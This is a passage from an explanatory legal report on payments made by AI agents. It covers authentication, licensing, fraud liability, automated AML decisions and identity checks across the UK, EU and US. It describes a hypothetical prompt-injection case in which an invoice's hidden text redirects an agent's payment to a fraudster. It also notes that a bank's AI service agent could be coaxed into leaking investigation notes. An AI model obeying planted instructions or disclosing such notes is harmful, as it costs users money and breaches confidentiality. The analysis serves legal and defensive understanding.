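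An agent that picks a camera and places the order is working for the customer, so the payer's side has arguably initiated the payment, even if the shop collects the money. The law firm Ashurst takes this view and expects SCA to apply whenever an agent initiates a payment for a payer or sets up an arrangement for merchant-initiated payments. The merchant-initiated route fits a grocer that restocks a customer's groceries every month under terms she has already accepted, but not an agent that finds the grocer. The new EU regulation will make the category harder to misuse by defining it. According to the Council of the EU, firms have interpreted the term differently and relied on it abusively.

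Finally, the agent can find the camera and put it in the basket, and the bank can ask the customer to approve a payment of £400 to that shop. This human-in-the-loop arrangement satisfies SCA without any change in the law, but the customer delegates only the search and must still approve the payment herself. Approving one camera is little trouble, but it is a nuisance to approve each order when an agent reorders printer paper at night, and someone who gets twenty such requests a week may stop reading them.

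Freshfields also describes prefunded "AI wallets" that let an agent spend up to a capped budget without asking the customer. The cap limits the loss, but authenticating a transfer into the wallet does not authenticate the agent's purchases.

A bank that applies the rules strictly can therefore let a consumer's agent pay familiar payees, or make small or low-risk purchases from unfamiliar ones, without involving the customer. It must involve the customer in most other payments.

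### When the agent's provider needs a licence

The company that provides an agent may need a payment licence, depending on what it does with the customer's order and money. Under the new EU regulation, as under PSD2, firms that supply technical services such as data processing or authentication need no payment licence if they never hold the funds. The Council of the EU says payment initiation is not a technical service. Payment initiation means placing a payment order, at the customer's request, from an account at another firm. An agent that connects to its owner's bank and sends £900 to a plumber does almost exactly this, so its provider probably needs a licence. If the agent only passes a card token to a shop's checkout, the provider has a better argument that its role is technical. A provider that holds customers' money in a wallet will generally need a licence however the agent spends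 it.

Some providers may instead argue that they are commercial agents. The regulation exempts payments made through a commercial agent authorised to negotiate or conclude a purchase for only the buyer or only the seller. An AI shopping service that takes the customer's money and pays the shop might qualify, but not if it also concludes sales on behalf of the shops.

In the UK, a provider may need more than a payment licence. Albu reports that the FCA's list of activities that may require authorisation also includes credit broking, financial promotions and financial advice. A shopping agent that arranges for its owner to pay in instalments could be credit broking. The FCA expects some products to need authorisation at launch and others to need it later, as they change.

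Licensing also affects the customer's chances of a refund. When a licensed initiation provider places an unauthorised payment, the customer claims a refund from her own bank, and the bank recovers the money from the provider if the provider was at fault. If the provider is unlicensed, the bank may have no right to recover the money from it, which gives the bank a stronger reason to resist the refund. The customer might then have to rely on her subscription contract.

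### The invoice with hidden instructions

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published by the London security think tank RUSI on 2 December 2026, uses a hypothetical case to show how two sets of rules can both fail to cover a loss. A very small business lets its AI agent pay everyday bills of less than £1,000. A fraudster emails the business an invoice containing hidden instructions for the agent to pay into a different bank account, an example of prompt injection. The agent transfers the money without the owner clicking on anything or approving the payment.

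Suppose the invoice is for £900. The UK has two ways for victims of payment fraud to get their money back from a bank.

Under the 2017 regulations, the bank must normally refund the payment by the end of the next business day if the business did not consent to it. The business will say that it gave the agent permission to pay its suppliers, not a thief. The bank will say that the business knowingly gave the agent power to pay invoices, and that the payment order arrived through the agreed channel. As RUSI points out, permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details is much narrower than permission to choose recipients, and the rules do not settle which permission a customer grants by setting up an agent.

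The best evidence of what a customer authorised is their instructions to the agent, which the bank has usually never seen. American bankers have the same problem. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from an industry conference that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

English law on human agents helps only a little. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must normally carry out a payment its customer has authorised, even if a fraudster deceived the customer into making it. But the court said a bank must not carry out an agent's order if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the agent is defrauding the customer. Here, the software was tricked and was not itself defrauding the customer, and most banks would not find a £900 invoice payment suspicious.

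If the payment was authorised, the business can claim under the rules on authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster deceives someone into sending a bank transfer. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most consumers, charities and very small businesses, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost equally. The victim's bank may deduct up to £100, so this business would get at least £800 back.

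However, the rules define an APP scam as one in which the fraudster uses dishonest conduct to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into paying. "Consumer" here includes a very small business, but nobody at this business was deceived. RUSI notes that the rules do not explain what happens when the target is software. The bank can therefore resist the first claim because the payment was authorised, and the second because no person was manipulated. If it wins both arguments, the business loses the whole £900.

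The second argument is weaker than it looks. If the firm's bookkeeper had fallen for a forged invoice, the firm could have made an ordinary APP claim, even if the owner had never seen the invoice. It is hard to see why replacing the bookkeeper with software should remove that protection. In British criminal law, a false representation made to a machine can already count as fraud under the Fraud Act 2006, but the reimbursement rules have no equivalent provision.

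Using an agent can also make it unclear whether a loss that would otherwise be covered still is. According to RUSI, fraudsters set up copycat sites after the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and its website closed. In June, a scam-checking service reported that ChatGPT was including some of these sites in its answers. A shopper who follows such a link and pays by bank transfer has herself been deceived, and can claim under the APP rules. If her agent finds the same site and pays without asking her, she faces the same two arguments as the business with the invoice.

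The agent's setup matters as much as the law. If the business had let the agent pay only trusted beneficiaries without approval, the bank would have asked the owner to authenticate, because the new bank details would not have been on the list.

### The same invoice in the United States

Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, would not help this business because it protects individuals with accounts for personal or household use. Business transfers usually fall under state commercial law, in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. If the bank and the business have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the business is generally bound even by a payment it did not authorise. The business can avoid this by proving that the order did not come from anyone it had entrusted with payments, or from anyone who got in through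 its own systems. That would be difficult to prove when the attack came through its own AI agent.

A homeowner whose AI agent pays a plumber's forged invoice can at least use Regulation E. Under 12 CFR 1005.2(m), a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the "access device", such as a card or login, until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable if, for example, a family member or co-worker with the device exceeds the authority given.

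If this exclusion applies to agents, American consumers are worse off than British ones. In the UK, the owner's instruction to pay only existing suppliers matters. Under Regulation E, such a limit would be irrelevant between the homeowner and her bank, because she gave the agent access.

It is unclear whether the exclusion applies. Regulation E defines a "person" as an individual or an organisation, and software is neither. The bank could argue that the homeowner furnished access to the company that runs the agent, or that she initiated the transfer herself because the agent is her tool. She could reply that the fraudster initiated it by taking control of the agent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, has said that a transfer is unauthorised when a thief tricks a consumer into revealing login details and then uses them. That supports her by analogy, but the fraudster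 in this case never had her login details.

### The same invoice under the EU's new regulation

The Payment Services Regulation is not yet law. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none, and that as of 2 November Parliament had yet to vote and the text had yet to be signed and published. The chair of Parliament's economic committee said in May that she would recommend accepting the text unamended. According to PwC Legal (2026), the regulation will apply directly in every member state, and most of its technical standards are due 12 to 18 months after it enters into force.

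The regulation has no set application date yet, because its transition period starts when it enters into force. The Commission's original 2023 proposal allowed 18 months. Even with that period, a regulation published in January 2027 would not apply until the second half of 2028. PSD2 governs until then, so an EU business in RUSI's example has to argue that the payment was unauthorised, and it has no EU-wide equivalent of the British APP scheme.

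The recitals on scope, liability and authentication do not mention AI agents that pay on someone's behalf. They mention AI only as a tool that banks should use to detect fraud. Some of the new protections are still relevant to the invoice case.

One recital says that a payer may authorise a payment on "manipulated premises", and that courts should consider the conditions in which the payer consented. The business could cite this, although the recital describes fraudsters manipulating users rather than their software. The recital also rejects an automatic refund for every fraudulent payment as too expensive for banks and likely to make customers careless. The right to a refund after impersonation fraud does not apply here because it covers only consumers deceived by someone posing as their own bank, and this victim is a business deceived by someone posing as its supplier.

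Banks must also check that the payee's name matches the account number, and a bank that fails to do so properly is liable for the resulting loss. The check would catch the fraud if the hidden text changed only the supplier's account number, but not if it also supplied a new name to match. Under the final recitals, a payer can go ahead with a mismatched payment after a warning, although the law firm William Fry summarised the political deal as requiring banks to refuse such payments. An agent might receive the warning and dismiss it. Businesses that pay through automated channels can opt out of the check, and those are the businesses most likely to use agents.

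The business could still get a refund if the bank did not carry out the transaction monitoring that the regulation requires. In that case, the Council of the EU text requires the bank to refund fraudulent payments in full. If the bank did monitor the payment and let it through, the business is likely to bear the loss.

The regulation will at least make it easier to cap what an agent can lose. Customers will be able to set a separate limit for each payment instrument, per payment or per period. Raising a limit remotely will require SCA and, by default, a four-hour wait. These safeguards are meant to stop fraudsters who talk victims into raising their limits, but a low limit on a card that only the agent uses would also reduce the loss if someone manipulated the agent.

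### Banks that put the loss on the customer

American banks have started to settle this question in their contracts. On 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo added a section on third-party AI agents to its online access agreement, which covers roughly 70 million digital customers. Under the new section, an agent's instructions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). It also makes customers solely responsible for monitoring their agents.

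*AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) lists Citi, PNC and Citizens as banks with terms similar to Wells Fargo's. *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026) notes that several of the largest US banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. RUSI reports that JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon warned customers in October about "rogue agents" and urged them to understand the risks of a "liability transfer".

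These terms probably change less for consumers than the wording suggests. The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not let consumers waive their rights by contract, so a transfer that is unauthorised under Regulation E remains so whatever the agreement says. The terms have more effect where the law is unclear, as with the hijacked agent, because a customer who reads that she authorised everything may never make a claim. Business customers have fewer rights that cannot be waived. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

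A British or EU bank would find it harder to use the Wells Fargo clause against consumers. Its terms cannot remove its duty to refund their unauthorised payments, and under the new EU regulation any term that shifts the burden of proof from the issuer of a payment instrument to the consumer will be void. But the law lets a bank and its customer agree on how the customer gives consent, so a bank could try to include a term that treats any instruction from a registered agent as consent. In the UK, such a term would have to pass the fairness test for consumer contracts and comply with the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers.

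### May a bank simply refuse agents?

In its expectations of 24 November 2026, the FCA leaves each firm to decide whether to accept payments that an AI agent instructs. Albu reports that the regulator raises the same question about payments from digital wallets that agents control. The FCA neither told firms to refuse these payments nor promised that accepting them would be safe.

The Consumer Duty could be used to argue for or against letting AI agents authorise payments. Freshfields asks whether it might oblige banks to accommodate customers who want autonomous payments, but also thinks that protecting customers could sometimes mean restricting agents' access altogether. According to Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*, some online platforms have already restricted agents, while others have changed their fraud and chargeback practices to allow them.

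Whether a British bank can refuse an agent's payment order also depends on how the agent connects to the bank. If the agent logs in with its owner's password, the bank can forbid this in its terms, but can enforce the ban only if it detects the login. If the order comes through a licensed payment initiation provider, the bank has to treat it like an order from the customer, and can deny the provider access only for objective reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access. A general policy of refusing orders from AI would be a weak reason. Banks may therefore have the least power to refuse agents whose providers are regulated, which is probably how it should be.

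The FCA also plans a policy sprint with firms and technology providers on AI agents. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the regulator will develop a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

### Do the consent rules need replacing?

The case for keeping the present rules is that payers can already consent in advance, including to a series of payments, and that courts are used to holding people to what their software does. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The trades favoured B2C2, and the court judged what B2C2 knew by its programmer's state of mind when he wrote the code. On this view, contracts can settle the remaining questions. Ashurst finds it unclear who is liable when an agent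 exceeds or misreads its instructions, and wants contracts to address this clearly. Freshfields suggests that financial institutions use contracts to share the risk with agent developers while the rules remain uncertain.

The law firm Pinsent Masons, quoted in Glenbrook's *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like*, expects new rules. It says strong customer authentication (SCA) was designed for payments that people initiate and is poorly suited to agents that make many purchases for a consumer. It wants new frameworks for consent and authorisation, and clear rules on who is liable for error, hallucination and fraud.

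The case for new rules is stronger for authentication and liability than for consent. The programs in *Quoine* followed fixed rules, so a judge could ask what their programmer had in mind. No programmer specifies in advance how an agent built on a language model will read an invoice, but the test of consent still works because it depends on what the customer permitted, not on the agent's reasoning. Banks lack a reliable way to see that permission. Strong customer authentication (SCA) is a harder problem, because a shop that the agent has yet to find cannot count as "a specific payee" under any interpretation. Lawmakers would have to let customers authenticate a set of limits instead of a single payment.

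Contracts are also a poor way to allocate losses to consumers, who cannot negotiate with their banks, as the Wells Fargo terms show. The UK could close much of the gap in RUSI's example by stating that deceiving a customer's software counts as deceiving the customer. Freshfields thinks regulators might extend the APP approach to agents by analogy, but warns that banks' total exposure could be significant because agents can pay so quickly. A single hidden instruction might fool thousands of agents in an afternoon, and banks would then have to cover losses caused by software they neither built nor chose. If lawmakers make banks pay first, they will have to decide whether banks can recover the money from the agents' providers.

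None of this would help a customer whose agent makes a mistake. If the agent buys the wrong model of camera for £390 from an honest shop, her bank owes her nothing under the fraud rules of any of the three jurisdictions, because she consented to a camera for up to £400, the right shop got the money and nobody committed fraud. In the UK and the EU she can usually return goods bought online within 14 days, but that right does not cover a flight booked for the wrong date.

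## Which fraud and money-laundering decisions can a payment firm automate?

Whether a payment comes from a customer or her AI agent, a bank's software can score it, ask for another check, hold it or decline it without anyone at the bank looking. For instant transfers, EU law will soon leave banks little choice but to automate these decisions. Automatic account freezes can also be lawful, but they do far more harm when the software is wrong. From July 2027, EU law will require a person to be involved when a firm takes on or drops a customer. Reports of suspected money laundering go through a named officer in both the EU and the UK.

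### How a score becomes a decision

A bank might approve every payment that its fraud model scores below 60, ask for another check for scores between 60 and 90, and decline anything higher. The thresholds its staff choose matter as much as the quality of the model.

Because fraud is rare, most alerts from even an accurate system are false. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are fraudulent. Its system catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of the good payments. It therefore raises 900 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of the alerts are fraud, and it misses the other 100 frauds. In general, if a fraction *p* of payments is fraudulent and the system catches a fraction *d* of them while wrongly flagging a fraction *f* of the rest, the share of alerts that are fraud is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

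| Good payments wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | about 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | about 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | about 100 | about 90% |

A supplier's claim to catch 90% of fraud is of little use without the rate of false positives. Lowering the threshold for flagging payments catches more fraud but also flags more honest customers, so improving both figures takes a better model or better data.

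Whether 8% is good enough depends on what the alert triggers. For the £400 camera payment, let *p* now be the probability of fraud. If the bank lets the payment through, its expected loss is *p* × £400. If the bank declines it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*, where *C* is the cost of turning away an honest customer. Declining is cheaper whenever *p* is above *C* / (*C* + 400). With an invented *C* of £8, that threshold is about 2%, so the bank would decline even payments that are almost 98% likely to be honest. If the mistake costs £400 instead, as a long account freeze easily could, the threshold rises to 50%, so a score that justifies a message in the customer's app may be far too low to justify a freeze.

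The bank also chooses *C*, and it will tend to count a phone call and perhaps a lost customer, but not the customer's late-rent fee. Refund rules lower the threshold further, because a bank that has to repay victims loses more from every fraud it misses.

### Scoring a payment and asking for another check

Software already scores most card payments and online transfers, and the EU's current technical standards require some monitoring. The Council of the European Union's (2026) compromise text for the planned Payment Services Regulation goes further, requiring the payer's bank to monitor each payment before carrying it out and the payee's bank to do so before making the money available. If the payer's bank cannot show the payer that both banks did this, it must refund the payer. It can recover the money from the payee's bank if that bank was at fault, but it must first get evidence from that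 bank, which is a competitor.

The monitoring must take account of stolen credentials, the amount, known fraud scenarios, signs of malware, and abnormal use of any device or software that the bank supplied, but the text does not require it to use AI. The text also limits the data that banks may use. The payer's bank may use her payment history, her device and session data, and her typical behaviour when she logs in. The payee's bank may use a shorter list of data, which excludes her device and behaviour. These limits suit human customers better than AI agents, because a model that has learned how a customer types and when she shops could easily flag her agent's activity as fraud.

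The law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, puts the start date for the monitoring duties at 21 months after the regulation enters into force, three months later than the Commission first proposed. If the regulation enters into force in early 2027, the duties will begin in late 2028.

A bank's mildest response to a suspicious payment is to ask for another check. Software does this routinely, and it takes an honest customer half a minute. A doubtful score is a good reason to require strong customer authentication (SCA) even when an exemption is available, because the banks, not the payer, generally bear the loss if they skip SCA. But the check is weak against a fraudster who has persuaded the customer to pay, because the customer will complete it herself.

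### Holding or declining a payment

Banks' systems decline thousands of card payments without human review. For transfers, software usually stops the payment, but a member of staff may then call the customer before releasing it.

Under the new regulation, a bank may not refuse an authorised payment that meets the terms of the contract, unless the law provides otherwise. The main exception is fraud. If monitoring or other information gives the bank "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud, the bank must suspend the payment. It then tells the payer what it needs from her, tries to reach her, and decides whether to go ahead. If the bank had such reasons and did not suspend the payment, the payer bears no loss, and the bank has the burden of proving that it complied.

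An instant transfer leaves no time for any of that. The bank does not have to contact the payer first, and must decide using its monitoring and whatever else it knows. If it refuses the transfer, it must notify the payer, with specific reasons, within ten seconds of receiving the order. No bank could do this with human staff, so the regulation in practice requires delegated decisions, though it never mentions them here.

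It also restricts what the software can rely on. According to the Council of the European Union text, neither an unusual pattern nor a mismatch between the payee's name and account number is enough by itself to make a payment suspicious. This is a problem for models that work mainly by spotting anomalies. "Score 94, threshold 90" is not a specific reason and offers little justification. A bank would do better to record what drove the score, for instance that the payee's account was two days old and had received money from six other people that morning.

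The incentives still favour refusal. A bank that lets a suspicious payment through may have to cover the whole loss. If the bank refuses the order, the law treats it as never received, so the bank avoids the usual liability for not carrying out a payment. The rule on unusual payments discourages refusal, but a customer has to complain to use it, and few will complain about a refused £60 transfer once they have sent the money from another account.

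Similarly, the payee's bank may send the money back if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud, and must do so if those reasons are "clear and incontrovertible". For instant transfers, it must also give notice of the return within ten seconds of the original order. So a model at each bank may be able to stop the same payment.

British law gives banks more time. Since October 2024, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer is committing fraud may hold an outgoing transfer for up to four business days while it makes enquiries, but does not have to. It must normally tell the customer about the delay and the reason for it. The bank can therefore let software stop the payment and leave the harder decision of whether to release it to a person the next morning.

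### Freezing an account

Software can freeze an account as quickly as it declines a payment, but the harm from a freeze grows each day it lasts. The customer may be unable to buy food or receive wages. A long freeze will usually count as a significant decision under the GDPR and the UK GDPR, so the safeguards for such decisions apply.

The best-documented failures come from the US. In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million consumer accounts over several years because a faulty automated filter flagged deposits as possibly fraudulent. Customers could not access their money for an average of at least two weeks. The bureau said the bank could have taken other steps that would not have harmed them. Earlier that year, the bureau and a second regulator fined Bank of America $225 million over prepaid cards that carried unemployment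 benefits. The bank had replaced proper investigations with an automated fraud filter that froze people's accounts, and then made it hard for them to regain access.

The filters were faulty, but both banks also let a weak signal trigger the most drastic action available and did not promptly review the decision. At an 8% hit rate, a bank that froze an account for every alert in the example above would lock out nearly 10,000 honest payers a day.

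Under the EU's new regulation, a bank that blocks a card or another payment instrument over suspected fraud must give the payer specific reasons, beforehand if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless another law prohibits this. Within two business days it must assess whether the reasons still hold, and it must lift the block or replace the instrument once they no longer do. The regulation does not require a person to make this assessment. Rerunning the model on the same data would hardly be an assessment, though, and the GDPR gives a bank a separate reason to use someone who can overrule the software. The deadline applies to blocks on payment instruments, so a bank might argue that it does not cover a freeze on the account itself.

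Suspected money laundering leads to a different kind of freeze, which the bank may have to keep quiet about. Anti-money-laundering (AML) checks require a firm to know its customers, monitor their transactions and report suspicions to the authorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) bars firms from carrying out a transaction they know or suspect is linked to crime until they have reported it and followed any instructions from the financial intelligence unit, the national body that receives such reports. If no contrary instruction arrives within three working days, the firm may assess the risks and go ahead. If holding the payment is impossible, or would probably tip off the beneficiaries and frustrate efforts to pursue them, the firm carries it out and reports it immediately afterwards. Software can easily enforce the wait but is less suited to judging whether a delay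 would spoil an investigation.

### Taking on, refusing and dropping customers

Many online banks open ordinary accounts without an employee looking at the application, though this will get harder in the EU. Their software checks the identity documents, searches sanctions lists, assigns a risk level, and sends only the doubtful cases to staff.

*Article 76 Processing of personal data*, part of the same AML regulation, deals with AI directly. Paragraph 5 allows firms to adopt decisions that result from automated processes or AI systems, on three conditions:

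- the systems process only data that the firm obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence, meaning the checks on who customers are and what they do with their accounts;
- certain decisions are subject to "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness" of the result; and
- the customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a report of suspicion.

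The second condition covers decisions to start, refuse or continue a business relationship. It also covers decisions to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, such as a money transfer for a walk-in customer, and decisions to increase or reduce the checks on a customer.

This is stricter than GDPR Article 22. A person has to be involved whether or not the customer objects. The condition applies even when the firm accepts a customer, because the rules are meant to keep launderers out. It protects companies as well as individuals. It also covers the monthly rescoring that moves thousands of accounts from "low risk" to "medium risk" and changes the checks on them, which few people would think of as a decision about a customer.

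The list does not include ordinary payments from existing accounts, so software may hold or decline one for AML reasons without human involvement, though the other two conditions still apply. Read literally, the first condition could exclude information from other banks, which firms obtain under a different chapter.

The article does not define meaningful intervention or specify when it has to happen. If supervisors apply the GDPR's test for a human reviewer, a clerk who approves 400 accounts an hour will fail it. Supervisors might accept staff approving a narrow policy for simple cases and checking samples, but the words "any decision" make that risky to rely on. The safest course is for the software to gather the evidence and propose an answer, and for a person to accept or reject the applicant.

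The regulation applies from 10 July 2027, except for one part that applies from 2029. Until it applies, firms follow national AML laws and the GDPR. The UK and the US have no equivalent of Article 76(5), so a British or American bank can open a low-risk account automatically if its checks are good enough.

The AML regulation lets banks form partnerships to share information on higher-risk customers, but they may share AI output only if the process that produced it had adequate human oversight. The payments regulation will require banks to share data on suspected fraudsters. Under both regulations, a bank must assess any warning it receives before acting on it. It may not end a customer relationship just because another bank raised a flag, since one model's false positive could then shut the customer out of every bank in the country.

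Closing a customer's account usually takes longer. For most payment accounts opened since 28 April 2026, British firms must give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation, with exceptions for cases such as suspected serious crime. Nobody has good figures on how many closures are mistakes. The House of Commons Treasury Committee reported in 2024 that large banks had closed more than 140,000 business accounts in a year, but that count includes fraudsters, dormant companies and firms that ignored a request for documents. It also doesn't separate closures that software proposed from those an employee initiated.

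### Dismissing an alert

Someone has to review the alerts from a bank's anti-money-laundering (AML) monitoring before the bank reports anyone. Banks already use software to gather the customer's history and draft a summary. Some also let the software close alerts it classifies as harmless. Closing an alert is a decision not to report, and nobody outside the bank is likely to notice if that decision is wrong.

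The EU regulation does not require a person to decide whether to close an alert, but it requires firms to assess transactions against any relevant fact they know or have in their possession. A firm could breach that duty if its model closes an alert using only the payment data when a relevant fact was in an email to the branch.

In Project Hertha (2025), the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England tested whether using AI to analyse a whole payment system could help banks find more money laundering than they can from their own data. They created artificial data for 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions. The analysis helped banks find 12% more illicit accounts. For criminal patterns the banks had not seen before, the improvement was 26%.

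Because the researchers had generated the data, they knew which accounts were criminal and could count those missed, which no real bank can do. But real launderers adapt, and the project did not test software that closes alerts on its own. Suppliers' results come from real customers but don't show how many launderers the system missed. For example, Google Cloud reported in 2023 that its product had cut HSBC's alerts by 60% while finding two to four times as many that proved justified.

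A bank can get part of the answer by sampling. Suppose its software closes 10,000 alerts in a month, and investigators reopen 300 at random and find nothing they would have reported. With 95% confidence, the share of wrongly closed alerts is below about 1% (roughly three divided by the sample size), which could still mean up to 100 missed reports. The investigators would need to reopen about 3,000 alerts, and again find nothing, to lower that limit to ten. Sampling can also show that automatic closure is no worse than the people it replaces, if the bank has measured their decisions in the same way.

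### Reporting suspicion to the authorities

The three jurisdictions agree on the duty to report but differ on the mechanics.

| | EU, from 10 July 2027 | UK | US banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to report | Knowledge, suspicion or reasonable grounds for it, whatever the amount | The same | Knowledge, suspicion or reason to suspect, generally from $5,000 |
| How soon | Promptly | As soon as practicable | Within 30 days of detecting the facts, or 60 if there is no known suspect |
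| Who sends the report | The firm's compliance officer | The firm's nominated officer | The bank |
| The payment meanwhile | Hold it until the report is in, then for up to three working days | Ask the National Crime Agency for consent, which the law presumes after seven working days without a reply | No general duty to hold it |

Software can assemble the evidence and write the first draft of a suspicious activity report anywhere. Automating more than that would be hard in the UK, where staff pass their suspicions to the nominated officer, who decides whether to report them and can commit a crime by failing to. An officer who let a model make that decision would still face prosecution for its mistakes. Under the EU regulation, the compliance officer transmits the report. The regulation does not require the officer to read every one, but officers who must answer for the contents have good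 reason to.

US rules are the most open to automation because they put the duty on the bank. In 2022 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave itself the power to grant exemptions from its reporting rule, partly to help banks that develop new ways to comply. In October 2025, US regulators confirmed that banks do not have to document a decision not to report. This saves work, but a bank that lets software close its alerts would be unwise to skip these records, since they are the only way to find out what the software got wrong.

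The legal definition of suspicion is hard to apply to a score. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the English Court of Appeal held that a person suspects something if they think there is a possibility, "more than fanciful", that it is true. An 8% chance of crime is surely more than fanciful. If every alert in the earlier example amounted to suspicion, the bank would have to file nearly 11,000 reports a day, over 90% of them about honest people. Banks instead treat an alert as a reason to investigate, and suspicion as a conclusion the investigator may reach. If no one investigates, the bank cannot plead ignorance, because the law also covers firms that had reasonable grounds to suspect.

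Unchecked automation would probably produce too many reports of suspicious activity. Firms can face heavy penalties for failing to report, while the EU regulation protects those that report in good faith even if no crime took place, and US law offers similar protection. A firm that could write reports at almost no cost would therefore have a strong incentive to send more. American firms already filed about 4.6 million in the 2023 financial year, and investigators have to find the useful ones.

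### What the customer may not know

When a firm holds a payment for an AML review, the customer may never learn why. Under the EU regulation, a firm may not tell a customer that it has reported her, that it is assessing her transactions for a possible report, or that it may carry out a money-laundering analysis. In the UK, tipping off a customer can lead to up to two years in prison, and US law also forbids disclosure. These rules exist because a launderer who hears about a report will move the money.

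Delaying payments on suspicion can harm innocent people. In *Shah v HSBC Private Bank* (2012), a customer claimed more than $300 million after the bank delayed four of his transfers and would not explain why. He said that rumours of an investigation had led the authorities in Zimbabwe to seize his assets. The High Court dismissed the claim because the bank had genuinely suspected money laundering and was entitled to wait for consent and to stay silent.

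This secrecy weakens the safeguards that make automated decisions acceptable elsewhere, because a customer can't correct a mistake she doesn't know about. If a model has confused her with someone of the same name, one question would settle it, but the bank may be unable to ask without revealing the review. However, the exception in Article 76(5) removes the right to an explanation only in relation to the report. A bank that has reported a customer can still tell her that it refused a payment because the account details were false.

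AI customer service agents create a new risk of revealing a money-laundering investigation to the customer. An agent that can read the investigators' notes may disclose them if the customer asks cleverly enough. If an agent explains every delay except those caused by AML checks, customers can infer the reason when it doesn't explain theirs. Banks can deny the agent access to the notes and have it use the same wording for several kinds of delay.

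Someone other than the customer can still check the decision. Inside the bank, a second investigator can review the case without contacting the customer. In the UK, the Financial Ombudsman Service can accept evidence in confidence, so a bank can show it the file without showing the customer. But the ombudsman gets involved only after a complaint, and a customer who has been told nothing may not know there is a decision to complain about.

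## Can an AI system decide whether a person is who they claim to be?

In most cases, it can. American, European and British standards all let software carry out a remote identity check from start to finish. The main European standard generally allows this only if the software can read a chip in the applicant's document, and the highest American level requires a trained member of staff. Software is now very good at comparing two faces but much worse at telling whether a live person is in front of the camera, the weakness deepfakes exploit.

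A firm does not have to accept an applicant who passes the identity check. From July 2027, EU anti-money-laundering law will require a human to be involved in a bank's decision to take on a customer, whatever the result of the automated identity check.

### From passport to account

Suppose the woman in Leeds applies for an account with an online bank, using her passport and her phone. The process usually goes like this:

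1. The app asks her to hold her passport up to the camera and records it.
2. Software checks that the passport is genuine. It can inspect the printed page for holograms and signs of tampering, or read the passport's chip through the phone.
3. The app films her face. Software converts her face and the passport photo into lists of numbers, calculates how similar they are, and accepts them as a match if the score is above a threshold.
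4. Software looks for signs of a live person, such as natural movement or the way light reflects off skin. It may also ask her to turn her head.
5. The system accepts her, refuses her or refers the application to staff.

Two standards set out these steps in detail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) wrote its *Digital Identity Guidelines* mainly for federal agencies and the companies that check identities for them. The European standards body ETSI (2025) wrote TS 119 461 for trust service providers, such as companies that issue certificates for electronic signatures.

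Software can check an identity document by inspecting the printed page or by reading the chip, and the chip check is much stronger. Under the NIST guidelines, software that inspects the printed page may accept up to 10% of forgeries and reject up to 10% of genuine documents. ETSI sets no such limits, but it requires a video of the document because it considers a still photo insufficient. The check must cover at least three security features, two of which must change with the viewing angle. A chip contains the holder's details and photo under the issuing state's digital signature. A forger who alters the photo cannot produce a valid signature, so software can detect the change without judging the document's appearance.

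### Which steps software may take alone

NIST defines three levels of assurance, or confidence in the result of an identity check. At the first two, the whole check can be automated and remote. At the third, the applicant must be on site and attended by a trained agent, who may join by video if the applicant is at a kiosk the identity service controls.

ETSI sets two levels of identity proofing, Baseline and Extended, and its rules depend more on the document. Software alone can meet either level if it reads the document's chip and compares the applicant's face with the photo stored on it. If the applicant only films a printed document, staff normally have to help check it.

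| Remote check | May software decide alone? |
|---|---|
| US levels 1 and 2 | Yes |
| US level 3 | No, a trained agent must attend, and the applicant must be on site |
| ETSI standard, document read from a chip | Yes, at both levels |
| ETSI standard, printed document on video | Normally no, staff must help check the document |

Under the European standard, when staff remotely check a printed document and a face without automated help, the result can reach only Baseline, a lower level than software can reach with a chip. A firm may have staff and software compare the faces in parallel, but it must abandon the check if they disagree. Alternatively, software can compare the faces first and pass uncertain matches to staff.

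Staff who compare faces need training before they start and again every year. ETSI also requires employers to give them enough time and working conditions that do not impair their judgement.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes this standard, with some adaptations, the EU reference for checking the identity of people who receive qualified certificates. These certificates support the electronic signatures that EU law treats as equal to handwritten ones. The regulation applies from 19 August 2027.

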